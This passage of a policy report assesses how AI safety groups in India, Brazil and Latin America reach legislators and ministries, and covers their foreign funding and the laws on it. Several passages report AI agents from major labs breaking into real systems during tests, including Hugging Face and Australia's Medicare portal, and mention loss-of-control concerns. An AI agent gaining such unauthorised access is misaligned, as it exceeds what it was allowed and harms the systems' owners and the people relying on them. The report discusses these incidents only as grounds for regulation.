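The third event, on 20 February, was a panel of senior policymakers, including ministers from Singapore and Malaysia and the heads or deputies of the OECD and the World Bank's digital work. No Indian minister spoke. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the discussion. Mathias Cormann of the OECD wanted shared incident reporting, possibly with an international response centre later. Jaan Tallinn called for companies to slow the race to superintelligence. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on extreme AI risks and was one of the event's sponsors. The local co-host was the Digital Empowerment Foundation, an Indian charity that helps people get online.

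The events reached step 1 on frontier risk, because they got the subject discussed in front of officials, or by them, at a summit that had mostly moved on from it. They could hardly have changed the commitments. The evening event came after the announcement, and the opening day was only two days before it, when the companies must already have settled most of the text.

Duddilla Sridhar Babu, the IT minister of the southern state of Telangana, told the Imperial Hotel audience that his state would be a "regulatory co-builder" with initiatives such as AI Safety Connect, but it is unclear what this committed Telangana to do. The National e-Governance Division (NeGD), which is linked to MeitY, later published a one-paragraph blog post about the closing panel, *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), with a notice that the views were not its official policy.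 Neither the minister's remark nor the post is evidence of influence on policy. Hodes and his colleagues might answer that they aimed to build trust between companies and governments, which would take longer to show results. They also asked companies to come back with a pilot, a commitment or a metric, and it would be fair to judge the next meeting by how many did.

Foreign campaigners have reached Indian strategists without holding an event. *India's AI Gambit*, a report from NatStrat, an Indian security think tank whose convenor is a former ambassador, cites the Future of Life Institute's call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The report argues that India can legitimately demand responsible behaviour from the leading AI countries and companies. A security think tank is a promising audience for this argument because it is used to planning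 for unlikely disasters and does not have to report on start-up jobs.

### Incidents abroad and the planned AI law

The largest change came on 8 October 2026, eight months after the summit, when the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a consultation paper on a new AI law. Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach* points out that the government had previously argued that existing laws and voluntary norms were enough. The drafting committee had taken the same view less than a year before the announcement.

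Officials told NDTV that the most powerful models might come under separate rules (*India Weighs US-Style Frontier AI Safeguards As Government Prepares New Law*). They were considering vetting these models before release, possibly by testing them in a closed environment. The definition of a frontier model could depend on the computing power used in training, the model's capabilities, or both. For AI agents, the options included human approval of sensitive actions, limits on access to critical systems, incident reporting and a way to stop an agent that behaves unsafely.

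NDTV's report connects this to events abroad. In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models on national security grounds, then lifted the restrictions soon afterwards. Agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into real systems during tests, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The day before Vaishnaw's announcement, Shrivastava cited Mythos and the Hugging Face attack when he argued for proper regulation. No official in these reports mentions an Indian group, the summit or AI Safety Connect.

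The Guidelines may have helped. The committee's passage on loss of control includes human approval, monitoring and reporting, so officials had a text to draw on. But most documents on the subject include the same measures, and the committee had advised against mandatory approvals. The incidents better explain why the government went further. If so, Indian policy on frontier risk changed for the same reason as Australia's, although the victims were outside India.

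The government could still scale back the new approach. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported in mid-November that the draft law was in its final stages, with extra safety requirements for the most powerful models. About a week later, other officials told NDTV that the government wanted to rely on existing laws where it could and would not introduce a standalone regime. The consultation paper was still in internal review. Kazim Rizvi, who founded the policy think tank The Dialogue, thought India was right to take its time, while the Supreme Court lawyer NS Nappinai called for a robust law soon. All the officials spoke anonymously, so the reports show what some people in government were considering, not what the government had decided.

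MeitY has also encouraged sector regulators to move first. One official told Hindustan Times that if the ministry "gets tight, it affects everyone", whereas a banking or telecoms regulator can be stricter where the risk is higher. The telecoms regulator had published draft guidelines on 30 October that would require companies to report serious AI failures, including those in systems they buy from others. A group that wants a reporting rule for AI agents could ask this regulator to require reports of unauthorised actions even when they cause no damage.

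### Groups without an appointment

Digital Futures Lab, a research institute in Goa, was only loosely connected to the official process. CeRAI provisionally listed its representative, Urvashi Aneja, for the Chennai panel on governance in the global south. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI could be a natural partner for a shared collection of safety tests, but it is unclear whether the network has worked with the Indian government.

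The obvious candidates for an Indian frontier-risk group are Secure AI Futures Lab and the Indian contributors to Encode, an advocacy organisation that young people started in the United States. Neither appears in the committee's membership or notes, the Chennai programme, or the organisers' account of the evening at the Imperial Hotel. These records are incomplete, because the government has disclosed only which categories of respondents sent the 2,500 submissions, and the Chennai roundtables were closed.

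| Person or group | Best evidence | AI policy | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravindran and CeRAI | His chairmanship of the drafting committee and the summit working group | Step 3, possibly step 4 | Step 3 |
| Mohanty | Seat on the drafting committee; notes that cite his proposals | Step 3, probably step 4 | Step 3 |
| Carnegie India | Essay on safety institutes, without an official's acknowledgement | None shown | None shown |
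| AI Safety Connect | Events where Indian state officials spoke | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| Digital Futures Lab | Provisional listing in the Chennai programme | Step 1, if Aneja spoke | None shown |
| Secure AI Futures Lab, Encode's Indian contributors | None confirmed | None shown | None shown |

Ravindran and Mohanty score highest on frontier risk of anyone in Kenya, South Africa or India because they sat on the committee that wrote the passage on loss of control. It is unknown which member proposed that passage. Mohanty's scores do not count towards Carnegie India's because the ministry listed him as a NITI Aayog fellow.

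A newer group would do well to work with people whom ministries already appoint. A joint paper with CeRAI on how to classify AI incidents would probably have a better chance of reaching a drafting committee than the same paper under an unfamiliar name. India's law on foreign contributions may be another reason to work through a university. The drawback is that the university's priorities come first, and CeRAI's are mostly fairness, trust and voluntary standards. The group should agree with the university beforehand which recommendations on frontier risk will stay in the paper if an official asks for a shorter one.

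## Working with legislatures and risk agencies in Latin America

In India, a ministry chose the outsiders who helped write its AI guidelines. In much of Latin America, the text under discussion is a bill, so groups have to interest legislators instead. By February 2025, AI bills had been introduced in the legislatures of Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, according to *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America* (Levy Daniel, 2025). A small group has one advantage in a legislature, since a single member can file an amendment. Brazil's Senate also publishes drafts, amendments and the reasons for rejecting them, so anyone can check what happened to a proposal.

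Most of these bills follow the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by level of risk and sets duties for each level. Levy Daniel expected most of them to fail because they were vague, did not define AI clearly, or let the executive decide when the rules would apply. ChatGPT wrote one entire Costa Rican bill. Peru passed the region's first AI law in July 2023, but it had no concrete measures until a regulation followed in 2025.

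The legislators have copied Europe's rules on deployment risk and mostly left out its rules on frontier AI. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations carries "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Neither Peru's law nor the main bills in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico have a computing threshold or a provision on loss of control. A frontier-risk group could therefore ask legislators to add the frontier AI rules from a law they already use as a model.

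### The course of Brazil's bill

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, is the most developed in the region. A commission of jurists did the preparatory work in 2022, and Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in 2023. A temporary Senate committee on AI took it over. Eduardo Gomes was the rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's report and recommends which amendments to accept. The committee held 13 hearings, and senators filed 198 amendments. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal.

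The Chamber has been slower. Its president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee in April 2025, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro became its rapporteur in May. The committee planned hearings from June to September 2025, according to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), but it was still holding seminars in late November. In June 2026 Motta postponed the vote until the Chamber had talked to the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026).

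On 5 November the committee was still waiting for Ribeiro's report, and about 40 related bills were attached to the main one, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), an automated article that draws on the Chamber's record. On 11 November Gomes said a vote was still possible before the end of the year. On 3 December the Chamber passed a different major technology bill, on competition in digital markets.

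Because PL 2338 began in the Senate, any change by the Chamber sends it back there. This would normally make deputies reluctant to add a clause on frontier risk. But the Chamber will probably change the text anyway, since it has 40 attached bills and an agreement with the Senate to negotiate, so one more clause would cause little extra delay. A group should speak to both rapporteurs' offices, because the Senate can remove what the Chamber adds. It may also have to start again with new people when the next Congress takes office in February 2027.

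Even if the bill passes soon, most of it would take effect only 730 days after publication, so a duty written for today's models would first apply to models two years newer.

### General-purpose models and systemic risk

Brazil's bill borrows the European terms "general-purpose" and "systemic risk", but gives the second a different meaning. Gomes defined systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system that has a significant impact on fundamental rights. This definition depends on effects on rights and doesn't mention what a model can do. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophe would count, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen threatens the right to life. But the definition doesn't require regulators to look for that ability before anyone has used it.

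The table lists the main provisions of the late November 2024 version of the text (Gomes' *Complementação de Voto*) and what they would mean for a case like the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

| Provision | What it would do | Effect on a case like the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Every developer of a general-purpose system estimates its risks, including systemic risk | Probably none, because the agent was internal |
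| Documentation | Before a commercial release, the developer of a system with systemic risk records its tests and the risks it could not remove | None, for the same reason |
| Cooperation | Developers who offer a model through a programming interface help the firms that build on it to reduce risks | None |
| Incident reporting | Companies report serious security incidents to the authorities | Possible, if the regulator counts unauthorised access as serious |
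| Research exemption | The law does not apply to research, testing and development before release | Could exempt the agent altogether |

The exemption does not cover testing in real conditions, which might include an agent running uncontrolled on the internet. But for such testing the text mainly refers companies to existing laws on consumers, personal data, the environment and copyright, so it is doubtful that the new duty to report would apply.

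The self-assessment has a gap too, because developers have to consider only the uses they can reasonably expect, and a company doesn't expect people to make weapons with a chatbot. The regulator could also simplify or waive any of the duties on general-purpose systems.

Gomes presented all this as an improvement, writing that his text relied more on correcting harm afterwards and had moved away from Europe's precautionary approach, which critics considered disproportionate. Correcting harm afterwards, like the Indian committee's preference for evidence of harm, is poorly suited to rare disasters.

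The ban on autonomous weapons is the closest the bill comes to naming a catastrophe. But the law would exempt systems developed and used only for national defence, so the ban probably wouldn't cover most military weapons.

The incident rule is the easiest place to address loss of control. Its examples are danger to life, interruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of rights. The list is open-ended, so the existing sentence could also include an AI system gaining access to a computer network without its operator's authorisation. Legislators could add this example without reopening the definition of systemic risk, or a regulator could add it later by regulation.

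### Who shaped the provisions

The Senate's records link parts of the text to individual senators. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), the minutes of the committee's meeting on 5 December 2024, Gomes accepted an amendment from Senator Alessandro Vieira that extended the duties on general-purpose systems to generative AI. He partly accepted two more, which led to a requirement that developers of systems with systemic risk write technical documentation and usable instructions. He rejected four others that would have narrowed these duties, arguing that the duties applied only to systems with systemic risk.

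None of this is evidence of influence by a frontier-risk group. Vieira may have had outside help, but the minutes do not mention any. The term "systemic risk" could have come from EU law, which already used it, rather than from a local source. Under the four tests of attribution, crediting a Brazilian group would require a dated proposal with distinctive wording, and none has been found.

Gomes thanked the organisations that had supported his work, including the banking federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde, the industry bodies Fiesp and CNI, the cultural and broadcasting sectors, and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. He gave special thanks to the artists who had campaigned in public, but did not name any AI safety group.

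The three Brazilian organisations most likely to have raised the subject have left different traces:

- **ITS Rio** published a technical note on the Senate text in May 2024. ITS Rio (2024) argued that the AI industry works differently from social media platforms, so European rules for powerful "gatekeepers" were a useful inspiration but not enough, and that antitrust agencies needed faster powers. This is a concern about competition.
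- **CEGIA** takes part in governance debates, but no document found so far shows it giving evidence on the bill.
- **AI Safety Brazil** covers everything from biased algorithms to catastrophe. It has no known submission either.

Dozens of people must have spoken at the 13 hearings, so an evaluator should read the full witness lists before concluding that CEGIA or AI Safety Brazil did not testify. Senators decided whom to invite. For the September 2024 hearing, Senator Marcos Pontes filed a request naming the guests he wanted, including the lawyer Ana Bialer, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024). Bialer had already been on the agenda for a hearing that July. Senators can easily invite someone they have heard before, so a newcomer's first task is to persuade one senator's adviser.

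Congress has at least taken up competition, one of ITS Rio's interests. In December 2026 the Chamber passed, by 311 votes to 160, a digital-markets bill that would create a special unit for digital markets in Brazil's antitrust authority. The government says the bill drew on about 300 contributions from 72 participants, according to Último Segundo's *Câmara aprova regras de concorrência para big techs* (2026). ITS Rio may have been one of them, but so many people shared the demand that it would be nearly impossible to credit it to one institute.

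The Chamber has also been open to outsiders. Deputies could propose speakers by formal request, and the committee planned to arrange them in balanced panels. André Filipe Batista, a professor at the business school Insper, used his presentation to suggest exact wording. In *Contribuições ao PL 2338/2023*, Batista (2025) quoted the definition of systemic risk, unchanged since the Senate's November text, and proposed three more definitions to accompany it. A frontier-risk group could have asked for a similar slot and proposed adding dangerous capabilities to the definition of systemic risk.

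Ribeiro, who writes the Chamber's text, has since raised loss of control at a business summit in Brasília on 11 November 2026. He attributed the concern to leaders of large AI companies, including American ones, and said that some companies had trouble controlling their own systems. Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026) does not report him mentioning a Brazilian group. Gomes told the same audience that people must control the pace of AI.

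Like the officials in Delhi, Ribeiro seems to have learned about the danger from companies and incidents abroad. A local group could still help him turn his concern into a clause in the bill, which foreign chief executives are unlikely to do. But the group would have to compete for his time with better-organised interests. A Senate debate on the bill in August 2026 was mostly about journalism and copyright, according to Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026).

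Tying AI safety to the fight against disinformation can be politically risky, as changes to Brazil's AI bill suggest. The November text required developers of generative AI to identify, analyse and reduce foreseeable risks to rights, the environment, free expression and the integrity of information. Opposition senators objected to the wording on information integrity. The news site Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes removed that wording from the criteria for high-risk systems at their request. He also deleted the whole article on generative AI, including the duty to reduce environmental risks, although the objections were about free speech. If a frontier-risk group had attached a safety duty to the fight against disinformation, as the African agenda paper does in its early warning systems, it would probably have lost that duty too.

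### The proposal for a Brazilian institute

The Brazilian Center for International Relations (CEBRI), a foreign policy think tank in Rio de Janeiro, and ITS Rio have proposed an AI Safety and Opportunities Institute. Like the British and American institutes it is modelled on, it would do technical work and advise the government without regulating companies, but it would be adapted to a country that buys frontier models rather than building them. The name includes "Opportunities" because the two organisations want the institute to help Brazil adopt AI as well as avoid harm, which gives a development-focused ministry a reason to pay for it.

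Apart from the British precedent, an advisory role makes sense in Brazil because PL 2338 would already give enforcement to a coordinating authority and to the existing regulators of sectors such as health and banking. These bodies would probably resist another with similar powers. An institute without enforcement powers could test systems for all of them and would be easier to staff than a regulator. However, it could only ask a company for access to a model, and a company in California has less reason to agree to a request from Brasília than to one from Washington or London.

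Brazil's government has not adopted the proposal. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it announced a different AI safety institute, focused on environmental applications. People in Brasília expected progress during 2026, but no mandate or budget for either version is publicly known. The announcement shows official interest in the general idea, but it is hard to say whether CEBRI and ITS Rio influenced it. An institute focused on environmental uses might not test models for dangerous abilities.

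Congress could have written an institute into PL 2338 with guaranteed money, and did not. The bill would nonetheless create some places where technical groups could be useful:

- A committee of AI experts would advise the regulatory system, so an appointment to it would be worth pursuing.
- The authorities could accredit national or international organisations to check whether companies comply.
- Developers of general-purpose systems could write codes of good practice, which the coordinating authority would approve.
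- The regulatory system would periodically study whether the law needs updating.

The periodic studies best suit a group with a handful of staff, since a short paper on an incident like the Medicare breach would be relevant to the studies. Accreditation would require auditors, insurance and money that CEGIA and AI Safety Brazil probably lack.

Elsewhere in the region, safety groups have even fewer existing institutions or policies to build a proposal on. No Latin American government runs an AI safety institute. Ministers and senior officials from 20 countries met in Montevideo in 2024 and approved a roadmap for regional cooperation on AI, but Levy Daniel points out that it does not address safety. She suggests regional safety institutes, much as Orembo does for Africa. She also warns that a new administration may drop whatever its predecessor signed, which gives groups a reason to seek a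 law rather than a declaration when they can.

### Risk agencies and the Observatorio

AI safety groups can also work with the government offices that plan for disasters. The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which began work in February 2023, has tried this more seriously than any other group in the region. It publishes in Spanish on AI, biological risks and events that would block sunlight and ruin harvests, such as a nuclear winter, and calls its work "science diplomacy".

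Most disaster agencies have a wider mandate than they use. Under the Sendai Framework, which UN member states adopted in 2015, disaster risk reduction covers technological and human-caused hazards as well as floods and earthquakes. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) later commissioned studies of existential risks from technology, and its mid-term review of the framework called on governments to identify emerging hazards. An official who wants to add AI to a national risk register can therefore cite a commitment the country has already made.

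ORCG's *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks* explains why few have done so. Every country benefits when one of them prevents a global disaster, so each leaves the work to others. Politicians also get little credit for prevention, a problem development ministries share. The report cites an estimate that each dollar spent on prevention saves four to seven dollars in disaster response. That estimate comes from ordinary disasters, so a finance ministry could reasonably question whether it applies to AI.

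In its first nine months the Observatorio made contact with UNDRR's regional bodies, the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), and national risk offices. Its best result came in Argentina, where it wrote a chapter on extreme food catastrophes while the country was preparing its disaster plan for 2024 to 2030. The technical commission on risk information and scenarios put the chapter in its working manual, according to ORCG (2023).

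This access produced a text, which puts it close to step 4 on the five-step scale, but it has three limits. The account is the Observatorio's own. The chapter also belongs to a working manual rather than the national plan, and it is unclear how much of it survived, since Argentina elected a new president that November and his administration had no particular reason to keep its predecessor's drafts. Most importantly, the chapter is about food, and none of the contacts in the region that the Observatorio reports led to an official text on AI.

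Food went first for good reasons. Argentina is a major exporter of grain and beef, and the Observatorio's research on nuclear winter suggested that the country could adapt its farming fast enough to feed itself and keep exporting. An agriculture official can act on that without asking anyone abroad. The group's AI proposals were to develop national plans and regulations, monitor AI adoption for risks, and take part in international initiatives. A disaster agency controls only a small part of this, so the proposals gave it far less to do.

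A proposal on AI could be as concrete as the food chapter. The agency might plan for the failure of a payment system or power grid after an attack by an AI agent, and decide who would disconnect which systems and who would call the company. Most agencies already run blackout exercises, so this would add a page to an existing scenario.

By 2024 the Observatorio's AI work focused largely on Europe. ORCG (2024) reports that it joined several of the four working groups on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. At least one of these must have covered systemic risk, since three of the four did. The Observatorio was also in contact with Spain's AI supervision agency, Mexico's social security institute and two Mexican universities, and hoped to define joint projects with some of them. Its AI work had funding through 2025, but other areas were short of money, so the food work, which had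 gone furthest with a government in the region, may have been harder to fund.

The European work might help Latin America indirectly, since Latin American legislators copy European law. The Observatorio makes a related point when it lists "impactful regulation" among five reasons the region could matter in AI governance. But legislators may copy the wording without the substance, as Brazil's senators did when they took the term "systemic risk" and dropped most of its content.

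### Whether a group in Spain can be local

The Observatorio is based in Spain, so it is debatable whether it counts as a local group in Latin America. Its staff share a language with officials in Buenos Aires and Mexico City, but officials in Brazil speak Portuguese. The staff do not necessarily vote or pay tax in any of these countries, or live with the effects of their laws.

A group's location is a poor predictor of its access to policymakers. The Observatorio, working from across the Atlantic, got a chapter into an Argentine manual, whereas the policy documents of ILINA's own city show no trace of its work. Officials on a technical commission mostly want competent help with a subject none of their colleagues know, so the chapter's usefulness probably mattered more than the Observatorio's location.

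A group's location starts to matter when its work becomes political. A senator who adopts an amendment has to defend it, which is harder in a former colony if the idea came from a foundation in Spain. Location also matters after the document is finished, when someone has to notice that the ministry has a new director and arrange another meeting. So a group that wants to call its work local should have at least one person in the capital for longer than a single project, and that person should have a real say in what the group works on. The Observatorio could meet this standard through a partner in each country. Its interviews with people in the region and former Mexican president Ernesto Zedillo's prologue to the 2024 edition of its report give it local knowledge and standing, but it still needs someone there who can attend meetings at short notice.

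### Buenos Aires: research without officials

The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has the presence that the Observatorio lacks, but very little contact with government. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded it around the University of Buenos Aires. It has a couple of hundred members and is probably the largest AI safety community in the region. The hub runs courses with BlueDot, a British training organisation. Members also reproduce recent research in code at weekly workshops and compete in short research sprints.

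The hub's scholarship, AI Safety Argentina (AISAR), gives students a stipend and a mentor for six months. It is the clearest path in Latin America for an interested undergraduate to publish a first paper.

Its members work on problems that the large AI laboratories also study, including whether people can catch a model's bad intentions by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, and whether having two models argue against each other would help a human judge. Two projects are closer to policy. In one, members built tools to make tests of a model's help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons harder to fool, and in the other, they looked for loopholes in a proposed moratorium on superintelligence.

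Much of this work comes from hackathons and volunteers, and no university in Latin America has a permanent laboratory for technical AI safety. Good hackathon projects tend to stop when their authors graduate or take jobs abroad.

There is no public record of an Argentine official attending the hub's events or of the hub making a submission on one of the country's AI bills. This is partly because the government, as Levy Daniel notes, has encouraged an absence of regulation to attract investors and make Argentina an "AI hub". A ministry with that aim is unlikely to be receptive to a talk on restricting advanced models. The disaster commission that accepted the Observatorio's chapter may be more receptive. Two people from the hub could write the extra page on AI agents for its scenarios, and the Observatorio could introduce them to the commission.

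| Group | Best evidence | AI policy | Frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalizão Direitos na Rede | Thanks from the Senate rapporteur, in the minutes | Step 2 | None shown |
| ITS Rio | Technical note on the Senate text | Step 2, if the committee received it | None shown |
| CEGIA | None in the records of the bill | None shown | None shown |
| AI Safety Brazil | None in the records of the bill | None shown | None shown |
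| Observatorio | Working groups on the EU's code of practice, by its own account | Step 2, in Europe only | Step 2, in Europe only |
| Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub | Research papers | None shown | None shown |

The Observatorio's food chapter would score higher than anything in the table, but the scale rates work on AI.

### Two programmes that closed

Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship, which was based at the university ITAM in Mexico City, were two of the region's best-known training programmes. Both have closed, and no public explanation has come to light. A lack of money is the most obvious possible cause, because AI safety programmes in the region depend on very few foreign donors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, effective altruists lost a major source of funds and cancelled outreach across Latin America, but this does not prove that either programme ran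 out of money. Organisers may also have left, graduates may have moved abroad, or larger programmes elsewhere may have taken the best applicants.

The Mexican case suggests that backing from an established local institution, which advocates often say these programmes need, is not enough. The fellowship was at a well-known private university, but a host can provide rooms and a respected name without paying salaries or including the programme in its own budget, and programmes need salaries to continue.

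Mexico's Congress has a bill from the governing party, Morena, that would sort AI systems by risk using a traffic-light system. Hearings on the bill would be an obvious place to propose a category for frontier models, but with the fellowship gone, it is unclear who in Mexico City would do so.

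## Raising money abroad and the laws that limit it

Almost all the documented funding for AI safety salaries in Africa and Latin America comes from abroad. A group needs a lawful way to get that money out of the donor's country, and often needs permission to receive it in its own country.

### Documented grants

Much of the money for frontier-risk groups comes from Coefficient Giving, which the table lists as Open Philanthropy, its name when it made these grants. Its programme for people who work on global catastrophic risk had made more than 1,310 grants worth over $500 million, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. The donor publishes a short page on each grant, such as Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* and Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's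 money, also lists grants, as in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina*. AI Safety South Africa's figures come from its own appeal on Manifund, and no donor's page found so far confirms them.

| Recipient | Donor | Sum | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cecil Abungu | Open Philanthropy | $294,000 | Not stated | Fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for students and recent graduates in English-speaking Africa |
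| AI Safety South Africa | Open Philanthropy | $117,000 | By 2025 | General support |
| AI Safety South Africa | UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund | $134,000 | 2025 | Research on how to evaluate AI models |
| AI Safety South Africa | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $30,000 | 2025 | Cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town |
| AI Safety South Africa | Cooperative AI Foundation | $100,000, pledged | 2025 | The same fellowship |
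| Condor Camp | Open Philanthropy | $301,197 | 2023 | Residential programme for Brazilian students |
| Condor Camp | Open Philanthropy | $652,465 | 2024 | The same programme |
| Angela Aristizábal | Open Philanthropy | $390,155 | Probably 2023 | Programme on catastrophic AI risk at ITAM, Mexico City |
| AI Safety Argentina | Good Ventures | $77,000 | 2025 | Research scholarships at the University of Buenos Aires |
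| Observatorio | Open Philanthropy | $110,000 | Not stated | AI policy research and science diplomacy in the EU and Latin America |
| Observatorio | Open Philanthropy | $212,510 over two years | 2024 | AI Risk Explorer |
| Global Center on AI Governance | Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry | Not published | Current in 2026 | Its three largest projects, including the African safety hub |

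Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The first grant does not name ILINA, but Abungu coordinates ILINA and the grant's description fits ILINA's early fellowship. The date of the Mexican grant is inferred from *Announcing the ITAM AI Futures Fellowship* (AmAristizabal and Fernandez, 2023), published in July 2023.

The Global Center on AI Governance also lists the Gates Foundation, the philanthropic organisation Luminate, the German aid agency GIZ and a South African government department as funders. Meta, like Google, funded the Center by commissioning work, in Meta's case a report on how Turkey and countries in Africa and the Middle East could align their AI rules. The Center does not say how much any of them paid.

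The Brazilian researcher who connected gradual disempowerment with dependency estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent roughly $800,000 on AI safety capacity in Latin America. The six grants for the region in the table total about $1.74 million. Without the two for Condor Camp, they total about $790,000, so the researcher may have left out the camp, which had closed by then. Both totals are small compared with the $25.6 million over three years that Open Philanthropy recommended for BlueDot, the Buenos Aires hub's partner.

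Only one grant in the table to a frontier-risk group, the Observatorio's $110,000, is explicitly for policy work. It makes up less than 5 per cent of the $2.4 million listed for such groups. Some of AI Safety South Africa's general support may also have paid for policy work, but donors mostly funded training and research. This partly explains why ILINA and AI Safety South Africa have so little access to ministries.

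Not all the money for an African programme goes to Africans. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*, the Cape Town fellowship accepted about one in a hundred applicants, and its fellows came from eight countries, two of them African. Its stated aims included giving African researchers a way into the field and offering an alternative to people who have trouble getting visas for Britain or the United States.

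Competing with programmes abroad raises a group's costs, as ILINA's appeal on Manifund shows. ILINA wanted to pay each junior research fellow $12,000, up from $3,500 in 2024, in line with other fellowships on extreme AI risk. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal, a shortfall large enough to cover six stipends and a little travel.

AI Safety Nigeria reported on Manifund that it had "little to no unrestricted funding" over 12 months and that founders and volunteers did most of the work. It also says it organised Nigeria's first AI safety summit, with the head of the government's IT development agency as keynote speaker. If an event programme confirms this, the group has reached step 1 on the five-step scale, further than some better-funded groups.

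### How a fiscal sponsor works

ILINA receives its Manifund money through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a Californian charity that supports research on existential risk. BERI is its fiscal sponsor. The usual arrangement has five steps:

1. The group signs an agreement with a registered charity whose purposes cover the project. The agreement sets the fee and settles who employs staff and who owns the work.
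2. The donor pays the charity and names the project. For example, Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $450,000 "via the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative", according to Good Ventures.
3. The charity deducts its fee and holds the rest for the project.
4. The group asks for money as it needs it. The charity checks each request against the grant's terms, then pays the bill itself or transfers the money to the group.
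5. The group reports on what it did, and the charity accounts for the spending to the donor and the tax authorities.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor in this field, publishes a table that names both the project and the charity that receives the money. For AI Impacts, a small research project, it lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as the receiving charity. The table is a good model for any group that worries about looking secretive, because an official can see where the money went without asking.

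A sponsor saves a small group from having to found a charity before it can pay its first fellow. A US private foundation that gives to a foreign organisation without US charity status must either establish that the organisation is equivalent to an American charity or supervise the spending closely. Giving through a sponsor such as BERI avoids most of this. Sponsors can also help groups inside universities. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reproduces a grant description in which Open Philanthropy credits BERI with services that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

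Sponsorship costs AI Safety South Africa 8 per cent of its fellowship budget. At $20,500 per fellow that is $1,640, so the fees for a cohort of 15 would exceed the cost of another fellow. A bigger drawback is that under American law the sponsor must have the final say over how the project spends the money, so it can refuse an expense that the group thinks essential. If the sponsor closes or drops the project, the group may lose access to its own funds for months.

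American money also comes with lobbying rules. A public charity may do a limited amount of lobbying, and a private foundation cannot earmark a grant for it. Lobbying means trying to influence legislation, and US tax authorities have long included foreign legislation. Asking a Brazilian senator to file an amendment to PL 2338 would count, while commenting on a policy that a Kenyan ministry drafted generally would not. Technical advice is exempt if a legislative committee has asked for it in writing, so a group that committee staff contact by phone would need a written request to qualify.

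### What counts as political

The laws differ widely among the receiving countries, and the table covers the main restrictions on political work. Ministries can change the detailed rules faster than parliaments change the laws, so a group should have a local lawyer check the current text before it signs a grant agreement.

| Law | Activities it treats as political or forbids | A written comment on a draft AI policy |
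|---|---|---|
| India: Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010 | Party politics, and strikes or road blockades by groups involved in active politics | Probably allowed |
| Kenya: Public Benefit Organizations Act, 2013 | Raising money or campaigning for or against a party or candidate; putting up candidates | Allowed |
| Peru: Law 32301, 2025 | Paying for or advising on legal action against the state | Probably allowed, within an approved project |
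| El Salvador: Foreign Agents Law, 2025 | Activities with political or other aims that disturb public order or threaten national security or stability | Uncertain |

### India: registration and a ban on passing money on

An Indian organisation needs the home ministry's permission to accept a foreign donation. Full registration lasts five years and normally requires a three-year record, with at least 1.5 million rupees (about $16,000) spent on the organisation's main activities over those three years. A newer group can instead apply for prior permission to accept a particular sum from a particular donor.

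Parliament tightened the Act in 2020. Organisations must now receive foreign money through an account at one branch of the State Bank of India in Delhi, and may spend no more than 20 per cent of it on administration, down from 50. That limit can be awkward for a policy group, because most of its costs are salaries and some of those count as administration.

The 2020 amendment also forbids a recipient to transfer foreign money to anyone else, even another registered organisation. An established Indian charity therefore cannot act as a fiscal sponsor by receiving a foreign grant and passing it to a new group. The charity could still run the project itself, with the researchers on its own staff, but then the group would barely exist as a separate organisation. Using BERI would not help, because money from an American charity is still foreign.

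A university may be the easiest way around the Act's restrictions. The home ministry has exempted statutory bodies that the national auditor must audit, which should include IIT Madras. A donor could fund a joint project at its centre, CeRAI, with the money staying on the university's books. No foreign grant to an Indian frontier-risk group is publicly known. The Act is a plausible reason, though some groups may have received grants that were not made public.

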